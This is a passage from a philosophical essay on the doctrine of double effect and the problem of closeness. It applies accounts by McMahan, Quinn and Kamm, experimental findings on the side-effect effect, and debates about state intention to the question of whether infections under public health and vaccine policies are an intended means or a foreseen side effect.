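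Bennett thought these results absurd, which is why they are a problem for the doctrine. If the bomber does not intend the deaths, a rule against intended killing does not apply to him. In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, FitzPatrick (2006) describes the complaint as one of arbitrariness, in that anyone who can use the distinction to make one harmful act look better can do the same for others.

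The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known example, which Fischer and colleagues quote. A fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others as flood water rises behind him. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them arguing that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought anyone who believes in double effect would rightly reject this excuse, because his death is too close to what the cavers intend. But she admitted it is hard to say how close is too close, a difficulty known as the problem of closeness.

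The problem also arises for infection policies. A health authority may need children to catch a virus without needing any of them to feel ill, and a child's death would not help anybody.

### Would the plan still work without the harm?

Bennett's test for an intended means was to ask whether each bomber would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians so that enemy morale collapses and the enemy surrenders, while the tactical bomber aims to destroy a factory and expects the bomb to kill the people next door. The test gives the wrong answers unless we specify what else each pilot believes. If we change only his belief about the deaths, the terror bomber still expects morale to collapse, so both pilots fly. If we also change everything he would infer from that belief, both stay at home, because the terror bomber no longer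 expects morale to collapse and the tactical bomber infers that a bomb too small to kill the people next door would leave the factory standing. The test separates the pilots only if we remove the deaths and their effects while leaving their causes in place. The terror bomber then has no surrender to expect, but the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory.

Reactions to news also need careful interpretation. A health authority might introduce a protective measure that was bound to spread some infection, and merely tolerate that infection. It might still worry if case numbers were very low, because that could mean nobody had carried the measure out. The tactical bomber would be just as disappointed to hear that no civilians had died, because his bombs had probably missed. So we have to ask whether the harm itself contributes to the result, not only whether its absence would be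 bad news.

Even when we apply the test properly, it implies that the terror bomber does not intend the deaths. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) imagines that the civilians survive in deep shelters without their government knowing. The bomber's plan still succeeds, so their deaths are not necessary to it. McMahan calls the view behind this result the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends only what he believes is minimally necessary for his end, under the description that makes it useful to him. The description matters because a pilot can intend to bomb some civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, if he doesn't know they are among them.

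*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies to Bennett that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so he intends their deaths as a means to that appearance. This seems right about the bomber, who has no other way of producing the appearance. But McMahan points out a problem for followers of Aquinas. They say that if your only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range, you may intend only to stop him and merely foresee his death. But if the bomber kills in order to create an appearance, you seem to kill the attacker in order to stop him.

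The reply also fails for Foot's cave, where the man's death does not help clear the exit. The explosion clears the exit and kills him at the same time, and the cavers would escape even if he somehow survived being blown apart. *Plans and their Accomplishment* itself accepts that the simple answer will not handle more sophisticated cases.

### Harms that come with what is intended

Another solution is to treat a harm as intended if it is closely enough connected to something the agent intends. The closest connection is constitutive, meaning that the harm consists in the intended effect. When a man is blown to pieces, that is his death, whereas a drug might cause liver failure as a separate effect. Bennett objects that a person can intend an event under one description and not under another. For example, a man can intend to pull a trigger without intending to kill his wife, even if the two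 are the same act.

McMahan accepts the objection but changes the moral rule instead of the account of intention. On his revised doctrine, an act needs a stronger justification if the agent means to involve a person in his plans and strictly intends an effect on that person that meets one of these conditions:

1. The effect is itself bad for the person.
2. The agent believes that the same effect is bad for the person under another description.
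3. The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause the person a significant harm, or a high probability of one.

The second condition covers constitutive harms, and the third covers harms that are nearly certain to follow. McMahan says that intending to drop bombs on people, knowing what bombs do to them, is morally as bad as intending to harm them, without claiming that the terror bomber intends the deaths.

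The third condition requires a near-certain connection between the harm and an effect the agent intends on the same person, so certainty that a harm will occur is not enough to make it count as intended. The tactical bomber may be certain that people living beside his target will die, but he intends no effect on them.

This rule covers the person with the flame-thrower as well as the terror bomber, and McMahan accepts that. He thinks the attacker's guilt cancels the usual objection to harming him, and he calls such factors "nullifiers". Other nullifiers are consent and the victim's own duty, which explains why a court may summon people for jury service even though this restricts their liberty. McMahan does not say what counts as a high probability, which matters little for bombs but a great deal for a virus that makes most people slightly ill and kills very few.

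The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution to the problem of closeness has emerged. Even in the traditional comparison between an abortion and the removal of a cancerous womb, it is hard to see why the fetus's death is part of the surgeon's means in one operation and a side effect in the other.

### Direct agency

Quinn tried to avoid the question of whether the agent intends the harm. On his account, an agent exercises direct agency if he deliberately involves people for his own purpose and they come to harm from it, even if the harm is unintentional. A terror bomber, for example, need not intend that anyone die, but he does intend his bombs to hit people, which serves his purpose and kills them.

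Quinn also divided direct agency in two. It is opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, and eliminative when the agent removes an obstacle that the victims present, as when the cavers blast the man out of the exit. He thought opportunistic harm was harder to justify. A rough test is whether the agent would have been worse off if the victims had never been there. The terror bomber would have been, because he would have had nobody to kill, but the cavers would have walked out. A government that isolates an infectious traveller acts eliminatively, because without her there would be no danger.

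Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's account classifies some cases wrongly. In one example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam away with an invented story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. Quinn's account counts this as direct agency, because Jack deliberately involves Sam in a journey that serves Jack's purpose and Sam dies from it. Jack behaves terribly, but Sam's death is no more useful to him than the neighbours' deaths are to the tactical bomber, so it still looks like a side effect.

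We could try to exclude this case by requiring the harm to come from exactly the part of the victim's involvement that was useful. Jack only needed Sam out of the library, and Sam died because of where he went. But this brings back the problem of closeness, because Bennett can then say that the bomber only needed the civilians to *seem* dead, and that they died because of how he made them seem dead.

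The account also seems to give too much weight to small differences in how an agent harms people. Fischer and colleagues imagine a bomb near some valuable books. If we send an unsuspecting woman to carry the bomb away and it kills her, we have used her, so our agency is direct. If we instead move the bomb ourselves to the table where she is working and it kills her, we haven't used her, so our agency is indirect. They see no reason why the second killing would be easier to justify.

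McMahan's objection to Quinn concerns small risks. Suppose you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million risk of lightning, and lightning kills him. You involved him for your own purposes and he died as a result, but nobody would blame you as they would blame a terror bomber. Quinn could answer that direct agency matters only when the act would violate the victim's rights whatever the agent's intention, and asking someone to close a car window violates no right. McMahan replies that the request would still violate no right if you sent your uncle out *hoping* that lightning would strike him, because you wanted to inherit his money. Quinn's doctrine therefore gives no special reason to object to that request, although it should.

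### Loop and the doctrine of triple effect

The counterfactual test also has trouble with the looping track in Thomson's *The Trolley Problem*. Only the body of the man on the loop keeps the diverted trolley from coming round and killing the five, so hitting him is a means of saving them under the test. Yet Thomson thought it permissible to turn the trolley, since it seems odd that an extra bit of track could make such a difference, and she concluded that we should give up the doctrine.

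Kamm tries to save something like the doctrine by denying that you intend to hit the person in the Loop Case. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) explains her argument with an example. You want to give a party to have fun, but you won't do it if you have to clean up alone afterwards. You foresee that your friends will feel indebted and will therefore help. You give the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. If Kamm is right, the counterfactual test is unreliable, because it would count their indebtedness as something you intend.

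In *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, Pruss (2020) describes the principle of triple effect in terms of an act with three effects: a good effect that the agent intends, a bad effect that he foresees, and a further good that the bad effect produces. The agent does not intend this further good, but he counts it among his reasons for acting. In the party example, the further good is the help with cleaning.

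Kamm applies this to the loop case by dividing the danger in two. The trolley first threatens the five from the front. Turning it removes that threat but creates a new one, because the trolley will now come round from behind. The man's body stops it before it reaches them. She argues that you do not intend the trolley to hit him, because you need not be committed to making that happen. If the trolley were about to jump over him, you would not have to give it an extra push to make sure it hit him. You could even turn the trolley and then try to pull him off the track, which would be inconsistent if you intended it to hit him.

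Liao doubts that anyone in this situation wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. It would kill them just as surely from behind, so your aim is to stop it from hitting them at all, and only the one man's body does that. Your unwillingness to do anything further to bring about a harm is also weak evidence that you don't intend it. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts at a party, and you know that he is fatally allergic to them. If you pass him the tray so that he will die, you intend to kill him, even if you would not try anything else if he declined to eat. Liao also thinks that you take advantage of someone in much the same way whether you rely on his harm to remove an obstacle to your plan or to achieve the plan itself.

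These are good objections to Kamm's treatment of the loop case, where it is hard to find any benefit that does not depend on hitting the man. The party case is different because the fun has its own value.

The loop case is a weaker counterexample to the doctrine than philosophers once supposed. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, notes that most moral philosophers who had expressed a view thought turning the trolley was permissible. But respondents to an online survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser were split roughly evenly.

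### How people decide what counts as a side effect

Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest that people often judge an act first and then decide whether its harm was a means or a side effect, the reverse of the order assumed so far. In his best-known experiment, a company chairman approves a new programme because it will raise profits, and says that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. Some participants read that the programme would harm the environment, and others read that it would help. Although the chairman's attitude was the same in both versions, most people in the first group said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while most in the second denied that he helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this the side-effect effect.

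The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and towards a workman. Many people would be inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death. They would not say so if the person had turned the trolley towards the workman to save five people. The workman's death is not what saves the flower or the five people, so people seem to describe the cases differently because they disapprove of the first choice.

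Rakoczy (2015), in *The side-effect effect in children is robust*, tested for the effect in 54 children aged four and five. The children rated a side effect as more intentional if it broke a norm than if it conformed to one, whether the norm was moral or conventional.

Evidence also suggests that judgments about intention affect moral judgments. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects influenced how people described events with no moral significance. They argue that the distinction affects moral judgment mainly by changing whether people see a harm as intentional. If approval also influences those judgments of intention, people can reason in a circle, calling the harm a side effect because they approve of the policy and then defending the policy because the harm is only a side effect.

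Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants to estimate how much the distinction affects moral judgments. Each study compared a bad outcome that someone caused as a means with one caused as a side effect, and participants judged what the person should do or whether the act was wrong. Feltz and May analysed three kinds of study separately, and also compared studies in which the person touched the victim, typically by pushing him in front of a trolley, with studies without such contact.

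| Study design | Studies | Overall effect | With personal contact | Without personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people rated both cases on a scale | 31 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rated each case on a scale | 40 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| People chose between categories, such as permissible and impermissible | 30 | odds ratio 4.9 | odds ratio about 7 | odds ratio 2.2 |

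The first two rows give differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. An odds ratio of 2.2 means the odds of someone accepting the act were a little over twice as high when the harm was a side effect. Feltz and May report an odds ratio of 19.48 for the categorical studies with personal contact. This must be an error, because its logarithm, 2.97, lies outside their own confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. A logarithm of 1.97 fits the interval and their other statistics, and gives the odds ratio of about 7 in the table.

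The effect is real but small when nobody physically touches the victim. The cleanest comparison puts a large boulder behind the man on the looping track. The trolley would then stop even without him, so his death becomes a side effect. In Hauser's study, 72% of people accepted turning the trolley with the boulder there and 56% without it. But in two later studies, by Zimmerman and by May, the boulder made no difference, with 89% accepting both versions in one and 77% in the other. Feltz and May think the studies that found no effect were probably too small to detect a weak one.

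Public health policy resembles the studied cases that involve no physical contact. Officials who decide not to buy a vaccine never touch the people who fall ill, so we should not expect people to react as strongly as they do to pushing a man off a bridge. A harm that is a means may hardly feel like one, especially to those who like the policy.

Approval is not the only influence on these judgments. Feltz and May cite several studies of trolley cases in which people rated deaths caused as a side effect as less intentional than deaths caused as a means. These results also come from stories about trolleys and company chairmen, so applying them to health policy is an inference. Still, the influence of approval is a reason to distrust the labels that officials and their critics use. It is safer to ask what would happen to the protection if the infections did not occur, because people can answer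 that without deciding whether they approve of the policy.

### Three infection policies

Most of the policies that matter here resemble one of three simple types:

- **A.** An authority lets some people catch a virus because their infections protect others.
- **B.** An authority takes a protective measure that also leads to some infections, but the measure would work just as well if nobody caught anything.
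- **C.** An authority withholds protection for another reason, such as cost, and people become infected as a result.

Letting chickenpox circulate to limit shingles looks like A, as does building herd immunity through infection. The live oral polio vaccine and discharging hospital patients into care homes look like B. Lifting a lockdown to restore ordinary life looks like C.

Policies A and C can involve the same omission. Similarly, McMahan's bystander could let a man die either to avoid breaking her own bones or to make his organs available. As McMahan points out about a similar case, a special objection to refusing for the sake of his organs does not give her a duty to save him, since she could still refuse because of the harm to herself.

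Similarly, an authority may have no duty to provide an expensive vaccine, but there may still be a special objection to withholding it so that infected children will protect adults. Quinn's version would not support this objection if the children had no right to the vaccine. Under McMahan's version, the authority's reason for withholding the vaccine is enough to support it.

By the counterfactual test, the infections in policy C are a side effect. If the virus disappeared the day after the authority refused to pay for the vaccine, the authority would still have saved the money. But policy A can look like policy C when officials justify it by cost. Suppose they reject the vaccine as too expensive, but would have found it good value if they hadn't subtracted the benefit that adults get from children's infections. Their decision about cost then depends on the infections.

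Kamm's distinction is more useful here than in the looping-track case. A health authority might decline to buy a vaccine for a disease that is mild in children and dangerous in adults because it expects nearly all children to catch the disease while they are young. It would pay for the vaccine if unvaccinated children were likely to reach adulthood without immunity. The authority declines *because* the children will be infected, but it does so to save money. Under the counterfactual test, the infections are a means, since without them the authority would buy the vaccine. Kamm would say that the authority does not intend them. Even if she is right, it still relies on the infections and has to justify them.

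In policy B, the measure would protect people just as well if nobody became infected, so the infections are a side effect by the counterfactual test. *Plans and their Accomplishment* likewise describes deaths from the rubella vaccine as foreseen and regrettable but not intended. Quinn's account is stricter in some versions of B. Suppose a hospital moves some patients elsewhere to make room for others, and the moved patients catch a virus in the new place. The hospital deliberately involved them in the move to serve its purpose, and the move harmed them, so this is direct agency on Quinn's account. It is of the eliminative kind, since the hospital would have had more room without them. This case has the same structure as Jack sending Sam to the coffeehouse, which makes Quinn's classification doubtful. If the virus then spreads to people already living in the new place, their infections are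 a side effect even on Quinn's account, because the hospital had no use for them.

Policy A fails the counterfactual test because nobody would be protected if nobody caught the virus. The infections are therefore an intended means. They may be opportunistic or eliminative, depending on how the protection works. If contact with infected children renews adults' immunity, the policy is opportunistic, because the adults benefit from the children's presence. If infection makes young people immune so that they cannot pass the virus to their grandparents, the policy is eliminative, because it removes a danger the young people would otherwise pose. On Quinn's view, the opportunistic policy is harder to justify.

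But this does not mean that the authority intends anyone to become ill or die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million children catch the virus. Nine in ten have a fever and a rash, one in a thousand goes to hospital, and one in a hundred thousand dies. If children without symptoms spread the virus just as well as those with symptoms, the policy would work even if no child had symptoms. If only children with symptoms spread the virus, the authority also needs some children to have symptoms. It does not need the thousand hospital admissions or the ten deaths in either case, and a child who dies early in the infection may protect fewer people than one who recovers.

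How much of this harm counts against the authority as though it were intended depends on the solution to the problem of closeness:

- On the narrow conception, only the infections count, along with any symptoms that are necessary for spreading the virus.
- A constitutive test adds little, because infection can occur without illness. An authority could argue that a silent infection that leaves a child immune does her no harm at all.
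- McMahan's third condition covers the fever and rash, which are highly probable for each child, if they are bad enough to be a significant harm. It does not cover death, because each child's risk is only one in a hundred thousand.
- Quinn's direct agency covers the deaths as well, provided that the policy violates some right of the children, since the children die from the very thing in which the authority involved them.

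McMahan's test gives a strange result for large populations. If ten deaths are expected, the chance that no child dies is about one in 22,000, so the authority can be practically certain that its policy will kill somebody. But his condition concerns what an intended effect is likely to do to a particular person, and no particular child is likely to die. An authority could therefore infect any number of children, and under this test their deaths would be side effects as long as it chose a disease with a low enough fatality rate.

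The authority deliberately imposes a risk of death on the children, much as a surgeon does on her patient in a dangerous operation. But the surgeon's patient is the one who stands to gain. Even if the authority is right that it never intended any of the children to die, it has to explain why they should bear a risk for somebody else's benefit.

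## Can a government intend a harm, or only foresee it?

We can say what the terror bomber intends because he is one person with one plan. When a government leaves a vaccine out of the childhood programme, usually scientists give advice, a committee votes, a finance ministry limits the budget and a minister signs. They may all agree on the decision for different reasons.

Suppose three members of a vaccine committee vote against a vaccine. The first wants the virus to keep circulating because infected children protect adults. The second thinks the vaccine costs too much, and the third worries about its safety. The infections are a means for the first member and a side effect for the other two. No reason has majority support, so it is unclear what the committee itself intends.

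### Whose reason is the committee's?

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains group intention in terms of shared plans. In his example, two people paint a house together, one to change its colour and the other to get rid of mildew. Despite their different reasons, they share an intention to paint it if each intends that they do it together, each will fit his part to the other's, and both know all this. On this account, the three committee members jointly intend to leave the vaccine out, but they do not jointly intend to protect adults through children's infections. They would come closer to jointly intending that protection if they had also agreed to reconsider as soon as too few children were catching the virus to protect anyone.

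Philip Pettit goes further and argues that a group can hold views that most of its members reject. Suppose another committee has agreed to leave a vaccine out only if infected children protect adults and this protection is worth the children's illness. Its members might answer as follows:

| Member | Do infected children protect adults? | Would that be worth the children's illness? | Leave the vaccine out? |
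|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote only on the decision, they approve the vaccine. If they vote on each question and follow the answers, they leave it out, although only one of them favours that. Pettit thinks a group that wants to be consistent over time must sometimes follow its answers to the separate questions. The committee would then have a reason of its own, and the infections would be its means of protecting adults.

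Another approach is to look at a policy's official rationale instead of anyone's state of mind. David Enoch (2007) reports in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* that Seana Shiffrin proposed understanding the intentions in double effect "more objectively", in terms of the reasons for an action, though he is not sure what she means. One difficulty is that governments can choose the rationale that sounds best. Jeremy Waldron raises a related doubt about legislatures, whose members may vote for the same text with different aims and agree on nothing beyond it.

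We could also attribute to the committee whichever aim best explains its decision, by asking what would have changed the result. If the first member of the original committee learned that infected children do not protect adults, she would switch sides, but the vaccine would still lose by two votes to one, so her aim made no difference to the result. If the third member had supported the vaccine from the start, the first member's switch would have reversed the decision. This approach can therefore give different answers about the committee's aim even when the first member's intention is the same.

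### Enoch's argument

Enoch thinks these difficulties matter less than they seem to, because the distinction between intending and foreseeing has no intrinsic moral significance for states. He first separates two readings of the distinction. On the mental-state reading, it depends on whether the agent has the harm in mind as an end or a means. On the causal-structure reading, it depends on whether the good result comes about through the harm, whatever anyone has in mind. He thinks other proposals, such as asking which reasons the agent acts on, amount to one of these readings or a mixture of both.

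Enoch argues against the causal-structure reading with what he calls the appropriate-question test. If a feature of an act matters morally, it should make sense to ask about it when deciding whether to do the act. An official might know how many people will die under each of two plans and still ask whether the deaths will contribute to the rescue or merely accompany it. Enoch finds such questions inappropriate. He has a similar but weaker reaction to someone who knows the death tolls and asks "how many of them will be killed by me?"

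The test is harder to apply to the mental-state reading because asking about one's own intentions may change them. Here Enoch draws on Thomson's and Scanlon's objections to judging an act by the agent's state of mind.

He also suspects that people use the distinction to evade responsibility, a charge he traces to Sidgwick. The criminal law does not always let them. If a man fires into a crowd because he enjoys the sound of the shot, knowing that he will almost certainly kill someone, a court can convict him of murder even if he did not aim to kill anyone. A minister who expects a policy to kill a hundred people cannot escape responsibility for their deaths by saying that killing them was not his purpose. But defenders of the doctrine can agree, since its proportionality condition already covers side effects.

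These objections apply to individuals too. Enoch thinks the case against the distinction is stronger for states, for roughly these reasons:

1. It is uncertain whether states have mental states. If having a mind is a matter of functioning in certain ways, a state with stable procedures for making decisions might qualify. If it requires conscious experience, it probably does not, since "there is nothing it is like to be France".
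2. Even if states have intentions, these need not matter morally in the way that a person's do. Kant thought that a good will has value in itself, even if it achieves nothing, but it is hard to believe this of a finance ministry.
3. We often attribute an intention to a state only after deciding that it is responsible, so the intention cannot then be our evidence for holding it responsible.
4. Questions about causal structure seem even less appropriate when officials ask them. Their job is to look after the people whom a policy affects, not to keep the state's own record clean.

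The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that public officials are obliged to get their hands dirty for the greater public good.

One objection to Enoch is that laws express attitudes. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes defend a theory of this kind, which suggests that a state tells some citizens they count for less when it harms them as a means. Enoch replies that, on their theory, expressing an attitude is just acting on the reasons it provides, so we could leave out expression and discuss the reasons directly. This is a fair criticism of their definition, but citizens may still have grounds to resent a government that adopts a policy because it will make them ill.

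Enoch denies only that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm has intrinsic significance, so a rule against intending harm could still be useful, in public health as in war.

Enoch's argument is more convincing against the mental-state reading than against the causal one. People's reactions to the appropriate-question test depend on how the question is phrased. It sounds cold to ask whether deaths are "on the causal path" to a benefit, but a committee member could properly ask, "Are we relying on these children getting ill to protect somebody else?" Enoch would probably say that this restates the problem, as he says of appeals to rights. It is appropriate to ask whether a policy violates anyone's rights, but we still have to explain why people have a right against being harmed in one way and not another. Even so, if the test can give opposite results for the same feature of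 a policy, it cannot show that the feature is irrelevant.

### Can governments shelter behind omissions?

The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made a similar argument about omissions in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters about eighteen murders, an estimate from one disputed study. A government must then choose between two packages of policies that are identical except that one includes the death penalty, and more people will die if it chooses the one without. Since the government must have some criminal justice policy, they argue, it cannot call its choice a failure to act.

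They add that state intention is "obscure". A government that rejects a drug-safety rule does not intend to kill anyone in particular, but they do not think this makes the resulting deaths acceptable.

If they are right, a government cannot defend leaving children unvaccinated by saying that it did nothing, because it chose one vaccination schedule over another.

Lee (2011), in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, thinks Sunstein and Vermeule seem committed to saying that the government killed people when the US Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995. Many states then raised their own limits, and Lee cites an estimate that this caused 12,545 deaths over the next ten years. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would also justify other injustices by the state if these were expected to prevent more injustices.

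Adam Hosein, in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, replies that they have confused two distinctions. Whether someone acts is a different question from whether she does harm or allows it. If your car has mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian, you have to turn the wheel to avoid killing him, and if you do nothing, you still kill him. Similarly, a state may need courts, inspectors and a large budget to avoid imprisoning innocent people, but it does harm if it imprisons them, whereas it only allows harm if it fails to prevent a burglary.

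This seems right, and it means that a government that chooses never to buy a vaccine still allows infections rather than causing them. But part of Hosein's defence of states does not apply to infections. He argues that a state is not usually responsible for murders it fails to prevent, partly because a murderer freely chooses to kill. Neither a virus nor the toddler who passes it on chooses to infect anyone.

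A government may also share responsibility for a harm if it stops people from protecting themselves. Hosein discusses someone who ties your hands so that you cannot fend off an attacker, and who therefore seems to share responsibility for your injuries. He thinks states are different when they fairly restrict everyone's use of force to make each person safer. A government that banned private sales of a vaccine to keep a virus circulating could not use that defence, because the ban would make children less safe for the benefit of adults.

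Hosein and Lee disagree about whether a state's duty to protect its citizens makes harming them easier to justify. Lee imagines variations on the novel *Sophie's Choice* in which a guard tells Sophie to kill a prisoner, or else her five children will stay in a camp where they may well die. Killing him would be intentional, while the children's deaths would only be foreseeable. Lee thinks Sophie's duty to protect her children might still outweigh her duty not to kill the prisoner, at least if he has murdered someone. Lee also thinks a state's duty to protect its citizens could work similarly.

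Hosein replies that a duty to protect someone is also a reason not to harm her. A bodyguard who punches her client fails at her job, just as she would if she let someone else punch him. Lee denies that the duty adds anything here. He argues that if I owe you money and steal from you, I violate my duty not to steal but not my duty to repay you. The bodyguard is the better comparison for public health. A debt is a duty to hand something over, and a theft doesn't breach that duty. But a health authority has a duty to keep children well, and it cannot fulfil this by relying on their being ill. It owes adults protection too, so its duty to protect is not by itself a reason to favour them over the children.

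### Does state intention survive these arguments?

Hosein's paper does not discuss intending and foreseeing directly, but he says his arguments could easily be modified to cover harming people as a means. His main reason for applying ordinary morality to states is that the people who act for the state, such as police officers and firefighters, are moral agents. This is a good reply to the idea that morality changes completely when someone takes public office. But it doesn't establish what a committee intends when its members disagree, because a firefighter who drives over someone makes that decision alone.

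Carol Steiker (2005) defends the distinction for states more directly in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She argues that an execution is a purposeful killing, and that the government's special duties do not make the murders it fails to deter morally equivalent to executions. In an example that Lee discusses, a mother fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend, who kills the child. Because she has a duty to protect the child, she cannot excuse herself by calling this an omission, but Steiker thinks she is much more culpable if she wanted the child to die than if she disregarded a risk.

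Lee accepts that purposeful harm can be worse, but denies that this settles what a government should do. In Lee's example, you own the last twenty Picassos and a reckless friend has stolen nineteen. He will take them out on a yacht in a storm unless you destroy the one you have left. Deliberately destroying a painting is worse than being careless with one, but it may still be right to destroy one to save the other nineteen. The example is a problem for Steiker if she wants an absolute ban, but not for the comparative version of double effect.

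In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina propose using mathematical functions to set how much benefit an act must produce before it may breach a moral constraint. A government using these functions would still have to decide which harms the constraint covers, so it would need a way to tell harms that are means from harms that are side effects.

### What would show a policy's intention?

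Courts investigate the purposes of governments without deciding whether governments have minds. Under the US Constitution, a policy that officials know will disadvantage a group can be lawful, even if adopting it in order to disadvantage that group would be unlawful. Massachusetts, for example, gave military veterans, nearly all of them men, priority for civil service jobs. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the woman who challenged it had not shown that legislators chose it "because of" its effect on women and not merely "in spite of" it.

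Two years earlier, the Court had considered a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for racially integrated housing. It said that evidence of a discriminatory purpose could include the events leading up to a decision, departures from normal procedure, and minutes, reports and statements from the time. If such evidence showed that discrimination played a part, the authority could still defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

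The same methods would work for a health policy. Minutes can show which reasons members discussed, as the British vaccine committee's minutes from 2021 do. But a secretary writes minutes for several readers, and an argument that appears in them may have persuaded nobody. Minutes are more informative if they also record why members rejected an alternative. For example, if a committee rejected an equally cheap vaccination schedule because it would leave too few children infected, that would be strong evidence that the committee intended the infections.

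Economic models provide a more precise test. When economists estimate a vaccine's costs and benefits, they may include the protection that adults get from contact with infected children. Removing that protection from the model shows whether the recommendation depends on it. The committee may not have followed the model, though, so we also need to know how its members used the result.

Stated objectives are the easiest evidence to find and to manipulate. "Reducing illness in the whole population" sounds better than "keeping children infected", but both could describe the same policy. It helps to look at what officials would count as failure and how they planned to respond. If infections fell and the authority proposed to raise them again, for instance by delaying another measure that would protect children, it would be treating the infections as a means. Officials' worry about low infection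 numbers would not be enough to show that.

Investigators should collect this evidence before they decide who is to blame. Enoch warns that people infer a state's intention from its responsibility. This fits Knobe's finding that a side effect seems more intentional to people who disapprove of it.

### If only the causal structure is known

Often the evidence will not reveal a shared purpose but will still show which benefits the infections were supposed to produce. This is enough to apply a version of double effect like FitzPatrick's, which concerns what could justify an act rather than what the agent intends. Enoch thinks FitzPatrick's version really depends on causal structure, because this structure determines which good intentions are possible.

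Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine would give children 120 units of health by preventing illness. Other patients would lose 100 units because money for their care would go to the vaccine, and adults would lose 50 units of protection because fewer children would be infected. If all these effects count equally, the vaccine does 30 units more harm than good, but it does 20 units more good than harm if we ignore the protection that depends on infected children.

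Moral views differ on how much weight to give those 50 units. Consequentialists count them in full. On the absolute version of the doctrine, their weight is zero because they cannot help to justify leaving the children unvaccinated. A comparative version could give them a weight between zero and one, and the authority could then justify its decision only if that weight was more than 0.4, since 0.4 times 50 is 20. This calculation can be done without knowing what any committee member intended, but the doctrine does not supply the weight.

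The causal facts alone can still mislead us. Suppose the authority leaves children unvaccinated to protect adults, but the children's infections turn out to give adults no protection. On a strict causal reading, the infections were not a means to anything, but it would be absurd if the authority had less to answer for because its plan failed. Conversely, officials might reject a vaccine solely because of its cost, before anyone suspects that infected children protect adults. Adults may benefit, but the officials did not rely on that benefit and do not need it to justify their decision.

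So we should examine how officials expected the policy to work when they argued for it, as well as what actually happened. If their argument depended on the children being infected, they have to defend using those infections to protect others, even if each official privately regretted them.

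## How much risk to third parties is proportionate?

Even when an infection is only a side effect, the doctrine's fourth condition requires a proportionately grave reason. Writers on medical ethics often reduce this to comparing the amounts of good and harm. Andrade (2019), in *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem*, takes it to mean that the good effect must be greater than the bad one. On his account, vaccination campaigns easily meet the condition because they kill a few people as a side effect and save far more.

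Most people who take on the risk of a vaccine also benefit from it. Weighing total benefits against total harms is less convincing when the harm falls on third parties, who bear the risk of a policy meant to protect someone else.

### More than a surplus of good

Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reports that the Catholic manuals generally used five standards to judge whether a reason was grave enough:

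- how bad the harm is
- how far it depends on the act
- how close it is to the act
- how certain it is to follow
- how strong an obligation the agent has to prevent it

How bad a harm is depends on its kind as well as its amount. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* points out that a small risk of a fatal allergic reaction might be far less acceptable in a medicine for acne than in a measure that saves many lives. Adding up benefits and harms would not always give this answer, because with enough patients the total benefit of clear skin could outweigh one death.

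It matters whether a harm depends on the act, because some harms would have happened anyway. Suppose an authority reopens the road into a town and a virus arrives with the traffic. If the virus would have reached the town a week later even with the road closed, most of the people who die would have died regardless, so the authority has fewer deaths to justify.

The closeness of an act to the harm it causes is harder to defend as a separate standard. A long chain between them usually makes the harm less certain or gives other people a chance to prevent it. But if a virus is almost sure to pass through ten people and reach a hospital ward, it is hard to see why the ten steps should make the policy easier to justify.

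Adding up good and harm does not account for the agent's obligations. A health authority has a duty to protect children, so it needs a stronger reason than a stranger would to leave a child exposed to infection.

Cataldo's list gives no weights, so two officials could apply it honestly and disagree. Still, it shows that an official who reports only the net number of lives a policy will save leaves most of the questions unanswered.

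### Walzer's extra requirement

Michael Walzer defended the minimisation requirement in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) describes his reconstruction of double effect as a central argument of that book. Walzer holds that people who foresee harming others must be willing to take on more risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. Steven Lee (2004) explains that Walzer calls this "double intention". Soldiers must not intend to harm civilians and must also intend to reduce the risk to them, even if this makes their own work more dangerous.

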